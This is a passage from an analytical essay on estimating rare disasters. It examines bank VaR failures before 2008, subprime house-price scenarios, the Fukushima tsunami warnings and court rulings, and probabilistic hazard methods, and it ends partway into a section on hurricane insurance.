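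UBS's own inquiry, which Risk.net summarised in *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, found that the bank's VaR and stress tests relied on five years of "relatively positive growth". It also found that UBS had not analysed the risks specific to the housing market.

There were warnings before the crisis. Some competitors began to reduce their exposure to American housing in the third quarter of 2006. UBS's own research group published analyses of the weakening mortgage market and gave investors a presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?". But these analysts did not expect AAA securities to suffer, so even a manager who read all their work could still have kept the top tranches. The Commission wrote that nobody could have foreseen the practical effects of the crisis or how fast it developed, which may be true of the details. It still concluded that UBS had violated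 the legal requirement of proper business conduct, because the bank had neither assessed the risks correctly nor limited them adequately.

### Whether the window was too short or too long

*The Turner Review* blames short windows of historical data for much of the failure of VaR. After a calm year, VaR is low, so banks take larger positions. When volatility rises, VaR rises and banks sell at the same time, which pushes prices down further. The Review also argues that models that use a short window and assume a bell curve can greatly underestimate the chance of extreme losses.

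*VaR Is From Mars, Capital Is From Venus* (Finger, 2009) was a reply from RiskMetrics, a firm that had grown out of JP Morgan's work on VaR and sold advice on it. Finger argues that VaR forecasts what today's portfolio could lose in the near future, in today's market, and that nobody should expect it to set an upper limit on losses in a crisis. A forecast can be tested by counting exceptions, and some banks passed in 2008. Bank of America, which had begun updating its data more often, had two exceptions, almost exactly the expected number.

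UBS had 50 exceptions that year, or about one a week, even though its method was much closer to what the Review recommended. It used five years of data and gave every day equal weight. Finger concludes that the long window caused the underestimate in this case, because it kept the calm years in the calculation after markets had changed.

Under the ranking method, the 99% VaR from 250 days of data is about the third-worst loss. For an unchanged portfolio, it can therefore exceed the old record loss only after three losses have done so. With five years of data, or about 1,250 days, the VaR is about the 13th-worst loss, so 13 losses must exceed the old record first.

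The 50 exceptions are probably weak evidence about the mortgage tranches, though. According to Risk.net's *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue*, UBS stopped including its US mortgage exposures in VaR in early 2008 because it considered VaR inadequate for investments that were so hard to sell.

A comparison of two banks is inconclusive because their portfolios also differed. O'Brien and Szerszen had better evidence in the daily VaRs and trading results that the five US banks had supplied to the Federal Reserve. Before June 2007, these banks' VaRs were on average about twice as high as they needed to be for 99% coverage, and the banks had almost no exceptions. Part of the reason is that their trading results included fees and other steady income, which VaR leaves out.

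During the crisis, three of the banks lost more than their VaR on 2.7–4% of days, and the other two on 5% and 10%. At the first three banks, the average VaR was 40–70% of the level needed, and at the other two it was no more than 30%. Over the whole period, four of the five banks had an exception rate statistically consistent with 1%, because too few exceptions in the calm years offset too many in the crisis.

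Before the crisis, VaR was too high as a forecast for the next day. It became too low when markets changed and the banks' models took months to adjust. This evidence weakens the simplest account, in which calm data made VaR too low throughout the boom.

O'Brien and Szerszen also tested other methods on the banks' past trading results. Historical simulation was slightly more accurate with a one-year window than with a two-year window, both before and during the crisis, but its exceptions still clustered. A model that raised its volatility forecast after large gains or losses and lowered it after quiet days did better, and its exceptions did not cluster. But at the three better-performing banks, this model's VaRs during the crisis still averaged only about two-thirds of the level needed. Estimates of expected shortfall from a related model were also too low in the crisis, so using a measure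 of more extreme losses would not have been enough by itself.

These results support Finger on forecasting, but they do not show that a short window is suitable for setting capital. A bank has to hold capital before a crisis starts, and a model that reacts quickly gives a low figure until then. Youngman, in *Procyclicality and Value at Risk*, published by the Bank of Canada, calculated VaR for Canadian shares and corporate bonds with windows of one, three and five years. With the longer windows, VaR fell less in quiet periods and rose less in the crisis. Youngman accepts that a long window may produce worse short-term forecasts, but argues that it could make the whole financial system safer by discouraging banks from building up large positions while markets are quiet.

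Finger largely agrees with the Review about capital, including that the old rule failed. He thinks ten days is too short a horizon for setting capital, since dangerous positions build up over months or years, and he sees a strong case for no longer defining capital as a multiple of VaR. In his view, regulators had tried to turn a forecasting tool into a capital rule, and the result did neither job well. He wants to keep VaR as a quick-reacting forecast and set capital in some other way. The Basel Committee's *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* (2009) kept VaR and added further charges, including one based on a period of market stress.

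### Ratings, liquidity and incentives

Finger thinks the worst underestimates came from describing the investments wrongly, rather than from the choice of window or curve. For example, if a bank represents a mortgage security by the price history of corporate bonds with the same rating, its VaR measures the risk of those bonds. A longer price history would make that estimate more precise, but it still wouldn't measure the risk of the mortgage security.

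The ratings had the same problem. *The Turner Review* notes that rating agencies applied their techniques to new kinds of security that had no historical record. The banks could not have used a longer record, because these securities were too new.

Prices from a normal period also hide *liquidity* risk, the risk that a bank cannot sell an asset quickly without a large loss. UBS had invested spare cash in AAA securities that it expected to be able to sell within a month, and it had to write them down by $1.99 billion. Its CDO traders believed they could sell or hedge their $50 billion of top tranches at short notice. According to the Review, a lender who took an AAA-rated CDO of this type as security for a loan in April 2007 typically valued it at 2–4% below its market price. By August 2008 the discount was 95%, and even that figure was theoretical because lenders no longer accepted these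 CDOs at all.

Even with accurate data on past prices, a bank can also underestimate its risk if too many others have made the same trade. Finger gives an example from May 2005, when many investors each held opposite positions in two tranches of insurance against defaults by the same group of companies. The two tranches' prices normally moved together, with a correlation of 80–90%, so the position seemed hedged. Then some investors began to sell out, the prices moved apart, and the resulting losses forced others to sell. Nobody could have predicted losses of that size from past prices. Dealers who saw the orders might have noticed how many investors had the same position, but the price data did not include that information.

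The evidence on incentives is mixed. Haldane describes a seminar before the crisis at which British officials asked banks why their stress tests were so mild. One banker answered that nobody had any incentive to run severe tests, because in a severe shock staff would probably lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the authorities would have to rescue the bank anyway. This is one anecdote, but it came from people who knew how banks chose their scenarios.

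UBS's own inquiry found that pay had rewarded short-term profits. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks for bonuses, or that risk controllers had recognised the danger and ignored it. UBS's traders were still adding to their holdings of top tranches in the second quarter of 2007, which suggests that they believed the tranches were safe. The inquiry and the Commission can both be right, because a pay scheme can make people less likely to question a reassuring estimate of risk, even if no one acts in bad faith.

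### How much the short window explains

The Commission concluded that no single factor could explain the UBS losses, and the same is probably true of the banks as a group. For ordinary investments with long price histories, such as shares and government bonds, the data window explains a good deal. Data from a calm period produced low capital requirements, and *The Turner Review* plausibly explains how this encouraged larger positions. Haldane's figures suggest that a longer record would have raised the risk estimates substantially.

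This alone may not have been enough to exhaust the banks' capital. At the three better-performing US banks, a VaR about 1.4 to 2.5 times as high would have been enough during the crisis, which is less than the Basel multiplier of three. At the other two, VaR would have had to be more than three times as high. The multiplier was also meant to cover losses that built up over longer periods, as they did in this crisis, so the margin was smaller than these ratios imply. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the damage came from losses that continued well beyond ten days and from positions whose risk the models had hardly measured.

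The UBS tranches are the clearest case of unmeasured risk. If a longer window had quadrupled every VaR at the bank, in line with Haldane's figure for economic growth, the tranches would still have added nothing, because their VaR was zero. To estimate their losses, the bank would have had to ask what would happen to the underlying mortgages if American house prices fell, and its staff would have had to accept such a fall as realistic.

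## Deciding which unrecorded events to prepare for

Staff at UBS considered harsher assumptions but discarded them, and TEPCO modelled a tsunami that would flood the ground where its reactors stood. Both had thought of something worse than their records contained and had to decide how much weight to give it.

A credible event is one likely enough to be worth planning for. It has to be more than possible, but its probability in the period that matters can be below 50%. Homeowners, for example, insure against fire without expecting one. How likely the event must be depends on the damage it would do and the price of protection. Two people can therefore agree on an event's probability and still disagree about whether it is credible.

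### Lehman's house-price scenarios

In August 2005, about a year before American house prices peaked, analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers estimated the losses on a pool of new subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit records. They assigned probabilities to five scenarios for house prices.

| Scenario | Yearly change in house prices | Probability | Loss on the pool |
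|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | +11% throughout | 15% | 1.4% |
| Modestly aggressive | +8% throughout | 15% | 3.2% |
| Base | Slowing to +5% by the end of 2005 | 50% | 5.6% |
| Pessimistic | 0% for three years, then +5% | 15% | 11.1% |
| Meltdown | −5% for three years, then +5% | 5% | 17.1% |

Over the next three years, prices fell slightly faster than in the meltdown scenario. The analysts' loss estimate for that scenario was about right or a little low. *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues) put the likely losses on similar pools at 17–22%, and *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012) cites a later forecast of about 22%.

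Gerardi and colleagues split the growth in foreclosures into two factors:

df/dt = df/dp × dp/dt

Here f is the number of foreclosures, p is the level of house prices and t is time. The first factor is how strongly foreclosures respond to prices, and the second is how prices change over time. After reading reports that five large banks wrote between 2004 and 2006, Gerardi and colleagues concluded that the banks' analysts understood the first factor well but were far too optimistic about the second.

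Even Lehman's base case was optimistic. It assumed that house prices would grow by 5% a year, or about 2% after inflation of around 3%. Foote and colleagues cite a calculation that house prices rose by less than 1% a year after inflation between 1890 and 2004.

The probability-weighted average loss across the five scenarios is 6.0%, barely above the base case. It might be a fair guide for an investor who owned the whole pool, but it was of little use to the owner of a top-rated tranche, because only the meltdown scenario threatened to cause losses in that tranche.

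A 5% chance is also high by the standards banks set for themselves. Löffler (2008), in *Caught in the Housing Crash*, notes that banks typically aim to survive any loss with a yearly chance above about 0.1%, roughly equivalent to an A credit rating. A-rated companies have defaulted at a rate of 0.24% over three years. Lehman's analysts gave the meltdown about twenty times that probability, so a bank aiming for an A rating should have prepared for it even if it accepted every number in the table. The analysts were advising investors rather than setting the bank's capital, but they did not discuss the meltdown's consequences.

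Other analysts explained why they considered a national fall in house prices unlikely. In December 2005, analysts at one bank wrote that the risk "appears remote" because prices had not fallen over a full year since at least 1972. They were anchoring to the record, and analysts at another bank had already pointed out the flaw: the claim held only before adjusting for inflation, and real prices had fallen many times. Some analysts also remained optimistic after the boom ended. JPMorgan's analysts put signs of stabilisation in the title of every monthly update on house prices from December 2006 to March 2007, but their November 2007 update began with "UGLY!".

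The rating agency Standard & Poor's made the opposite mistake. It chose a severe enough event but badly underestimated the damage. In September 2005 it tested a 30% fall in house prices for half of a mortgage pool and a 10% fall for the other half, which was worse than the total fall of about 14% in Lehman's meltdown. It estimated losses of only 5.8% and expected no downgrades of investment-grade securities. Analysts at one of the banks ran the same scenario and got more than twice the loss.

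Recent data included no falling prices, which made that damage harder, but not impossible, to estimate. Gerardi and colleagues fitted a model to home ownership in Massachusetts from 2000 to 2004, when prices there rose by more than 10% a year, then gave it the actual prices that followed. It accounted for about 85% of foreclosures by the end of 2007 among subprime borrowers who had bought in 2004, and 63% among those who had bought in 2005. A model fitted to data from 1990 onwards, which included a housing slump, accounted for only a little over half and about a third, respectively. The longer record gave a worse estimate because the older data contained few people who had bought homes with subprime loans.

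Foote and colleagues use this evidence to dispute the popular account that bankers knowingly sold bad loans to ignorant investors. Investors had detailed data on the loans, and the insiders also lost heavily. Of the ten institutions with the largest mortgage losses by June 2008, six owned companies that made subprime loans. This suggests that many people in the business believed their own low estimate of the risk, though it doesn't rule out dishonesty in individual deals.

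### A warning in the price record

Löffler asked whether ordinary statistics would have given the crash a higher probability. Using only data up to June 2005, he fitted a simple model in which each quarter's change in house prices depends on the last one:

y<sub>t</sub> = a + ρy<sub>t−1</sub> + ε<sub>t</sub>

Here y<sub>t</sub> is the percentage change in quarter t, a is a constant, ρ is the share of one quarter's growth that carries over into the next, and ε<sub>t</sub> is a random shock. He then simulated 100,000 price paths up to the third quarter of 2008.

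The model's forecast depended on which house price index it used. With the Case-Shiller national index, which began in 1987, ρ was 0.92. Unusually fast growth then takes about two years to fade by half, so the model predicted that much of the boom would continue. Even in its 0.1% worst case, prices levelled off and declined slightly only after three years. With an inflation-adjusted government index that began in 1975, ρ was 0.53 and unusual growth faded by half in about one quarter. The 1% worst case then ended 2% below the actual level in 2008, so the probability in the model of a fall at least as large as the real one was more than 1%.

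Löffler argues that a careful risk manager would have distrusted the shorter series, because a standard test could not rule out that its growth rate would keep rising without limit. He concludes that either risk managers had failed to use the models properly or senior managers had ignored the results, and that the models themselves were not to blame.

That verdict slightly overrates the models. By the third quarter of 2008, the worst quarterly fall after inflation was 3.3% on the government index and 6.9% on Case-Shiller, so the successful forecast was of the milder crash. Löffler also compared the indices knowing that a crash had happened. A risk manager in 2005 who tried only the better-known series from 1987 would have found nothing alarming.

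Still, the warning required only public data and a textbook method, and at least one large institution was already using the right index. Fannie Mae, the government-sponsored mortgage company that collapsed in 2008, tested itself against an immediate 5% fall in house prices followed by a return to their long-term path. After three years, this scenario was milder than the 3% worst case from Löffler's model. Yet Fannie Mae said it aimed to withstand AA-level stresses, which implies a chance of failure below 0.1% over three years.

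The hedge fund manager John Paulson, who had no experience in mortgages, used a similar record. He and a colleague looked at the growth of house prices since 1975 and concluded that prices would have to fall by almost 40% to return to trend. Paulson made $15 billion by betting against subprime securities.

### The case for ignoring some warnings

People study Fukushima and the housing crash because they happened. A planner has to choose beforehand which of many possible events to prepare for, when most of them will not happen and a larger one can always be imagined. If TEPCO had accepted the tsunami estimate of 15.7 m, somebody could have asked why it did not prepare for 20 m or 30 m. Each extra metre of wall costs money that could be spent on reducing another risk.

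Even when a warning about a rare disaster is correct, the disaster usually does not happen within the period being planned for. Suppose the owners of 100 plants on different coasts learn that a 1,000-year flood would overwhelm their defences, and all of them pay for stronger ones. Over 40 years, about four of the plants will have such a flood. The other 96 owners will have paid for protection they never used, and some will conclude that the scientists exaggerated. Planners therefore cannot prepare for everything possible, and they need a way to decide which events to leave out.

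One way to decide which unrecorded events to prepare for is to set a cut-off by yearly frequency. The British nuclear regulator uses 1 in 10,000 for natural hazards, while the American design criterion gives no number. The IAEA's international safety principles set a target for damage instead, with a yearly chance of severe core damage of no more than about 1 in 10,000 at existing reactors and 1 in 100,000 at future ones. If a 1,000-year flood always caused such damage, the risk from that flood alone would be ten times the target for existing reactors. Protection would have to prevent the damage in nine out of ten such floods just to meet the target, with no allowance for fires, earthquakes or equipment failures.

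Applying a cut-off still requires an estimate of frequency, and the estimates for Fukushima differed widely. In 2002, the government's earthquake committee estimated a 20% chance of a large tsunami-generating earthquake somewhere along the Japan Trench in the next 30 years, or about one every 134 years. Even if only one in ten of these earthquakes flooded the reactor ground at Fukushima Daiichi, the yearly chance of flooding there would have been about 1 in 1,300, far above the British cut-off. Using its own trial method, TEPCO had estimated the chance of a tsunami above 10 m at 1 in 100,000 or less, well below the cut-off. In 2003, the committee rated the reliability of its evaluation as "slightly low" because it had so few earthquakes to work from.

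When the frequency is this uncertain, it makes sense to look for cheap measures that help over a wide range of sizes. A generator on a hill is useful whether the wave is 11 m or 15 m high. A bank can limit how much of one asset it holds without knowing how far the price might fall. Similarly, because economists cannot reliably predict bubbles, Foote and colleagues recommend that policymakers make the housing finance system able to survive large swings in house prices.

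However, few measures work against events of every size. In TEPCO's 2008 calculation, the water near the reactor buildings was at most about 2.6 m deep, but in 2011 it reached 5.5 m. Still water 5.5 m deep pushes on a wall with about four and a half times the force of water 2.6 m deep, and moving water adds more. Doors just strong enough to hold back the calculated flood might well have failed in 2011.

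### The break-even cost of protection

Comparing the cost of protection with the expected loss gives another stopping point. Suppose that a plant will run for n years, that an event with a return period of T years would cause a loss L, and that the protection has a chance e of preventing that loss. Ignoring interest, the most it is worth paying for the protection is:

C = e × L × [1 − (1 − 1/T)<sup>n</sup>]

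This example sets L at $90 billion, roughly what a Tokyo court ordered former TEPCO executives to pay the company in 2022, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*. A 1,000-year event has a 3.9% chance of happening within 40 years, so protection that always works has a break-even cost of 3.9% of $90 billion, or $3.5 billion. The last column of the table discounts future losses by 3% a year, because money the owner does not spend now could earn interest.

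| Return period | Chance in 40 years | Break-even cost | Break-even cost with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 3.9% | $3.5 billion | $2.0 billion |
| 10,000 years | 0.40% | $360 million | $210 million |
| 100,000 years | 0.040% | $36 million | $21 million |
| 1,000,000 years | 0.0040% | $3.6 million | $2.1 million |

Synolakis and Kânoğlu put the cost of placing the generators higher up at hundreds of thousands of dollars. Even if this had only a one-in-ten chance of preventing the meltdowns, it would have been worth up to $3.6 million at a return period of 100,000 years, or $2.1 million with discounting. TEPCO could therefore have believed the higher of its two frequency estimates and still had reason to move the generators. A sea wall costing $1 billion would be worth building against a 1,000-year event but not a 10,000-year one, so the dispute over frequency did matter for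 the wall.

Planners can also use this calculation to answer part of the objection that a worse event is always possible. Once a wave is high enough to destroy the reactors, a higher one adds little to the loss at the plant. Planners therefore need to estimate the probability that a wave will exceed the height at which serious damage begins, which is easier than estimating the highest wave that could ever occur. This does not help with harms that keep growing with the size of the event, such as deaths in a war, because the expected loss may depend mostly on the largest and rarest events.

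A company may also stop too early because it does not bear the whole loss. By 2022 the Japanese state had given TEPCO about 10 trillion yen in financial assistance towards compensation. If a company expects someone else to pay for most of a catastrophe, its break-even cost is much lower than society's.

### The 2002 evaluation in court

After the accident, residents, prosecutors and shareholders asked Japanese courts to decide whether somebody should have acted on the 2002 evaluation. The judges disagreed, partly because each kind of case involved a different legal question.

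Residents who sued the state won in 2020 in the Sendai High Court, which held that the responsible minister could have foreseen by the end of 2002 that a tsunami might rise above the reactor ground, and that failing to order protection by the end of 2006 was unlawful. On 17 June 2022 the Supreme Court overturned the decision by three votes to one. The majority's argument was about causation. The English text in the Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgments of the Supreme Court* (2022) shows that the majority never decided whether the evaluation was credible enough to require action. ABC News' *Japan court holds utility execs liable for Fukushima crisis* (2022) instead described the ruling as a finding that nobody could have foreseen such a tsunami.

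The majority considered what would have happened if the minister had ordered TEPCO to act. TEPCO would probably have built a sea wall designed for the tsunami it had calculated in 2008, which the judges called a reasonable estimate with a safety margin. The calculated tsunami did not rise above the reactor ground on the east side. The real tsunami also came over the east side and was much deeper, so the wall would probably not have kept it out. The majority therefore found that the state was not liable.

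Oddly, this reasoning makes it easier to excuse officials for ignoring a warning the further the event exceeds the one they were warned about. Justice Koichi Kusano tried to address this by asking whether the smaller, predicted tsunami would have caused a similar accident at the unprotected plant. He concluded that it probably would not, because the weaker earthquake would have left the outside power supply working. His answer also depended on luck, because Unit 4's fuel was out of the reactor that day and Unit 3 was temporarily drawing its power through Unit 2. He wrote that he was "filled with horror" at the role of chance.

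Justice Mamoru Miura dissented, arguing that the law required protection even against extremely rare disasters, so the minister could not wait for scientists to agree. He considered the evaluation a reasonable basis for action despite its uncertainty, because it came from a government committee that had considered the opposing views. In his view, the minister could have known by about July 2003 that protection was necessary. Miura thought that TEPCO should also have sealed doors and other openings, which engineers already knew how to do and which would have taken much less time than building a wall.

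Justice Hiroyuki Kanno, who sided with the majority, replied that before the accident no expert seems to have seriously argued that plants needed such protection as well as a sea wall. He and Miura disagreed about whether the industry's usual practice was an acceptable standard. Miura pointed out that no Japanese rule had told operators to rely on walls alone, and that regulators had probably never before licensed a plant on the assumption that a wall would keep its site dry.

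The Tokyo High Court followed the majority's approach in January 2024, according to a summary by Japan's Ministry of Justice (2024). It also held that nobody could have foreseen a tsunami above the reactor ground from a repeat of the 869 earthquake. That fits TEPCO's trial calculation for that earthquake, in which the main ground stayed dry.

The courts disagreed most clearly in the shareholders' suit. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO 13 trillion yen. The judges found that the 2002 evaluation had "a considerable scientific reliability" and that nuclear operators had a duty to prevent an accident even if the possibility was remote (The Asahi Shimbun, *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction*, 2022). They also found that making the buildings watertight could have prevented the disaster. On 6 June 2025 the Tokyo High Court cancelled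 the award and dismissed the shareholders' claim, which had grown to 23.4 trillion yen. It found that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami.

The criminal case had ended three months earlier, on 5 March 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of two former vice-presidents, Ichiro Takekuro and Sakae Muto (The Japan Times, 2025). According to the Supreme Court of Japan's summary, the charge concerned any tsunami that rose above the 10 m ground and entered the buildings with the emergency power equipment, so it did not require them to have foreseen a wave as large as the real one. The judges nevertheless accepted the lower courts' view that the accident was unpredictable. The law professor Masahide Maeda, in *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定* (2025), considers this the expected result under Japan's existing case law on negligence.

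The warning could have justified a precaution despite the acquittal. Criminal courts require strong evidence because a mistaken conviction does serious harm. An engineer can seal a door on weaker evidence, because only the price of the work is lost if the warning proves wrong. The 2025 shareholders' ruling is harder to discount on these grounds, because it was a civil case and the High Court reached the opposite conclusion from the District Court on much the same evidence.

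Kanno gave a good reason to judge decisions by what people knew at the time. A hospital is not negligent for lacking a treatment that no medical standard required and no other hospital used, even if an inquiry later finds that it would have saved the patient. The same reasoning applies to Lehman's analysts, who gave the meltdown a 5% chance. One crash cannot prove that their estimate was too low, since events with a 5% chance do happen, and a crash would have been only four times as likely if the true chance was 20%. Gerardi and colleagues think that at the start of 2005 a person could still reasonably have believed that house prices would not fall much. But by the same standard, people are responsible for acting on what they did know. Lehman's analysts had given the meltdown a high enough chance for a bank to prepare for it, and TEPCO had a calculation in which a tsunami flooded the area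 around its reactors. Even Kanno, who rejected the claim against the state, wrote that both TEPCO and the government seemed "excessively slow" in checking the 2002 evaluation and considering protection.

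## Methods for estimating events larger than the record

TEPCO's estimate of a 15.7 m tsunami and Lehman's "meltdown" scenario were both worse than anything in the records that planners normally used. Such estimates have to draw on other evidence. Geologists look for traces of older events, tsunami researchers model the fault, insurers simulate storms, and bank supervisors prescribe a bad year for banks to assume.

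### Reading older tsunamis from sand

Under the Japan Society of Civil Engineers' *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan 2016*, which replaced the 2002 method, investigators first use old documents, local traditions and maps to find places where a tsunami could have left sand that has since lain undisturbed. They then drill cores through the mud, going back several thousand years to when the sea was higher than it is today. In each core they measure the thickness and grain size of any sand layer, look for material from the sea, and check whether the land rose or sank at the same time. They also compare the layer with written records and other surveys, because storms and rivers can leave sand too.

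Geologists usually date the mud around the sand, since a wave can pick up shells and wood that are already centuries old. If leaves just below a sand layer died around the year 400 and leaves just above it around 550, the wave came between those dates. Volcanic ash of known age can narrow the range, as it did for the tsunami of 869. But radiocarbon dates are often uncertain by several decades, so sand of the same apparent age along 400 km of coast could come from one giant earthquake or from several smaller ones a few years apart, both of which have happened on the Nankai Trough.

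To estimate a return period from sand layers, a geologist has to assume that every large tsunami left sand, that the sand survived, and that somebody has recognised it. If a survey finds three layers in 3,000 years of mud, the central estimate is one tsunami every 1,000 years, with a 95% range of about 340 to 4,800 years if tsunamis come at random. If half of all large tsunamis left no lasting layer, the central estimate falls to 500 years. The 2001 survey of the Sendai plain, for example, missed the tsunamis of 1454 and 1611.

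The 2011 tsunami tested the method, because geologists could compare the sand it left with the known extent of the flood. On the Sendai plain the water left debris up to 5 km from the coast, according to a survey cited by the National Research Council, but geologists found that the continuous sand layer mostly ended after about 3 km. Further inland the water left only mud, which is much harder to recognise after a thousand years. Researchers who treat the edge of the sand as the edge of the flood will therefore underestimate the wave, and probably the earthquake too. This may be one reason researchers before 2011 put the 869 earthquake at only magnitude 8.3 or 8.4.

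A survey also needs undisturbed ground. Epstein (2011), in *A Probabilistic Risk Assessment Practioner looks at the Great East Japan Earthquake*, argues that TEPCO destroyed all traces of earlier tsunamis at Fukushima Daiichi when it levelled the site. Little was probably lost, because the original ground stood at 30–35 m, where few tsunamis can have left traces. The useful evidence lay on lower ground nearby. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) lists the lack of attention to thousand-year tsunamis among the main faults in TEPCO's and its regulator's risk assessment.

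### From possible earthquakes to a yearly probability

A plant designer needs to know how often the water will pass a given height at the plant. Probabilistic tsunami hazard analysis estimates this by adding up the contributions of all the earthquakes that might send a wave there:

λ(h) = Σ ν<sub>i</sub> × P(H > h | i)

Here λ(h) is the yearly frequency of waves above height h, ν<sub>i</sub> is the yearly frequency of earthquake i, and the last term is the chance that the wave from that earthquake exceeds h. A *hazard curve* plots λ against h.

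The analyst simulates the wave from each earthquake and, because simulations have errors, treats the result as the median of a range of possible heights. Suppose that an earthquake happens every 500 years on average and that its simulated wave is 8 m high. If the natural logarithm of the true height is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, the wave has a 23% chance of exceeding 10 m, so this earthquake produces such a wave about once in 2,200 years. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it does so about once in 3,800 years. The same change has a much larger effect on the return period of a 16 m wave, which rises from about 48,000 years to 1.9 million.

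Other uncertainties are about facts that nobody knows yet, such as whether the trench off Fukushima can produce a large earthquake at all. Analysts handle these with a *logic tree*, which has a weighted branch for each possible answer. In *Logic-tree Approach for Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis*, Annaka, Satake and Sakakiyama took the weights for competing hypotheses from a questionnaire to tsunami and earthquake experts, and the weights for estimation errors from historical data. Each path through the tree gives its own hazard curve. The paper shows the average of these curves and several percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th.

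The choice between the average and the median curve can decide whether a regulator requires protection. For example, experts might give a 40% weight to the existence of a large earthquake source offshore from the plant. If the source exists, a wave above 10 m comes once in 1,000 years, and if it doesn't, once in a million. The average yearly chance is then about 1 in 2,500, but the median is 1 in a million, because more than half of the weight is on the source not existing. A regulator with a cut-off of 1 in 10,000 would require protection if it used the average but not if it used the median. The average is the right one for comparing costs with expected losses, and in this example it stays above the cut-off until the weight on the source falls below about 10%.

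TEPCO staff tried the method on Japan's coast five years before the Fukushima accident. In *Development of a Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis in Japan*, they explained that a tsunami may still exceed the design height because so much about tsunamis is uncertain. On their most conservative assumptions, they found a roughly 10% chance that a tsunami would test or overrun the plant's defences within 50 years, according to *Japan engineers knew tsunami could overwhelm Fukushima plant*, a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. That is about 1 in 475 a year, some twenty times the British cut-off for natural hazards. TEPCO's trial estimate for a wave above 10 m was much lower, at 1 in 100,000 a year or less.

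TEPCO did not change its safety plans. It later described the work as a trial of a method still in development, and a former member of Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission told Epstein that the company had not adopted the method because the civil engineers' society had not yet accepted it. The engineers who did the work had noted that nobody had finished the next step, working out how the plant's structures would stand up to the water.

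### Testing the hazard curves

Sugino, Iwabuchi and Imamura (2017), in *Scenario Tsunami Source Modeling and Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Assessment Method*, examined how much a tsunami hazard estimate depends on which earthquakes it includes. They drew two hazard curves for a point off the Fukushima coast in 150 m of water, both dated 10 March 2011, the day before the tsunami. For the old curve, they used the magnitudes the government had expected in each zone. For the new one, they divided the plate boundary along the Kuril and Japan trenches into 22 segments and let neighbouring segments break together, which gave 93 possible earthquakes of magnitude 7.9 to 9.6. They also varied where the fault slipped most, with 15 patterns for the largest earthquakes. Where an earthquake had no known history, they estimated its frequency by extending the Gutenberg–Richter law from recorded earthquakes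 of magnitude 5 to 7.

| Yearly chance of a higher wave | Wave height, old sources | Wave height, new sources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 m | 4 m |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 m | 16 m |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 m | 25 m |

The 2011 tsunami was 6.9 m high at this point, before it grew in shallower water. With the old list of earthquake sources, the estimated chance of a wave that high was less than 1 in a million per year. With the new list, Sugino and colleagues put it at about 1 in 1,000, although the heights in the table suggest it is nearer 1 in 2,000. Either way, changing the list made the estimate hundreds of times higher. The old list already allowed a tsunami-generating earthquake anywhere along the trench, as the government's 2002 evaluation had proposed, but not one much larger than those on record.

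Sugino and colleagues designed the new sources after 2011 and based the slip patterns partly on that year's earthquake, so this was not a true forecast. They also found that for waves with an annual probability below 1 in 10,000, the new curves separated into three groups, one for each value they had tried for the spread of simulation errors, so the estimated height of these waves depended visibly on that statistical setting.

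Japan's official forecasts of earthquake shaking offer a harsher test, because seismologists published them beforehand. Epstein reproduces a table from January 2011 that gives the chance of very strong shaking (at least 6 on a scale that ends at 7) at each nuclear plant within 30 years. The chance was 84% at Hamaoka, on the coast south-west of Tokyo, and 0.0% at Fukushima Daiichi. Allowing for rounding, 0.0% implies a yearly chance below about 1 in 60,000. In March 2011, the shaking at Fukushima Daiichi reached an estimated 6 or more.

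A single miss in a table of 18 sites could be bad luck, but the seismologist Robert Geller, whom Epstein quotes, pointed out that Japanese earthquakes that had killed ten or more people since 1979 had struck places with relatively low official probabilities. Geller wanted to discard the maps and tell the public to prepare everywhere. Engineers would still need an estimate to decide how much to prepare for.

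### Maximum earthquakes without the historical record

Some seismologists no longer use the historical record to estimate the largest earthquake a subduction zone can produce. In *The GEM Faulted Earth Subduction Interface Characterisation Project*, Berryman, Wallace and colleagues (2015) prepared estimates for 79 subduction zones and segments for use in hazard models around the world. They concluded that the historical period is too short to give a reliable maximum for any zone, and assumed instead that an earthquake could break a zone's whole length, up to magnitude 9.6. Under this assumption, local conditions mainly affect how often such earthquakes happen. At the Manila trench, for example, perhaps only 15% of the plate motion builds up as strain, so they allow for a giant earthquake but expect it to be extremely rare.

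Berryman and colleagues call this assumption perhaps the most contentious part of their approach. It avoids the error that seismologists made off Fukushima, but it is hard to test. If a trench goes three centuries without a very large earthquake, supporters of the assumption can reply that the return period is longer. The dispute is then about how often the largest earthquake occurs rather than how large it is, and the evidence on frequency is no better.

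The Japan Society of Civil Engineers went less far. In its 2016 revision, it explains that it had relied on the largest recorded tsunami in 2002 because techniques for estimating tsunamis were still developing, and that it had expected engineers to add new knowledge as it arrived. Under the revised method, engineers still vary a chosen earthquake and take the worst wave, but they should now also consider great earthquakes elsewhere in the world, as well as submarine landslides and collapsing volcanoes. The society does not offer a universal maximum height.

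The revision adds a hazard curve as a second calculation. Analysts can combine the curve with the chance that equipment fails at each water level to estimate the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. If water reached the reactor ground once in 2,500 years and half of those floods damaged the core, the chance would be 1 in 5,000 a year, twice the international target for existing reactors. This calculation can show how much risk remains from floods above the design height, which the height alone cannot show.

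### Simulated storms after Hurricane Andrew

Insurers also had few large events to work from, and the property they insured kept changing. Until the early 1990s, American insurers commonly priced hurricane cover by averaging a few decades of their past claims. Florida had few severe hurricanes in the 1970s and 1980s, while its coastal population grew quickly.

Suppose a storm in 1950 destroyed 2,000 of a county's 20,000 houses. If the county now has 100,000 houses, each three times as expensive, the same storm would destroy 10,000 of them and cost fifteen times as much. An insurer who looks only at the old claims will underestimate the loss, even if the list of storms is complete.

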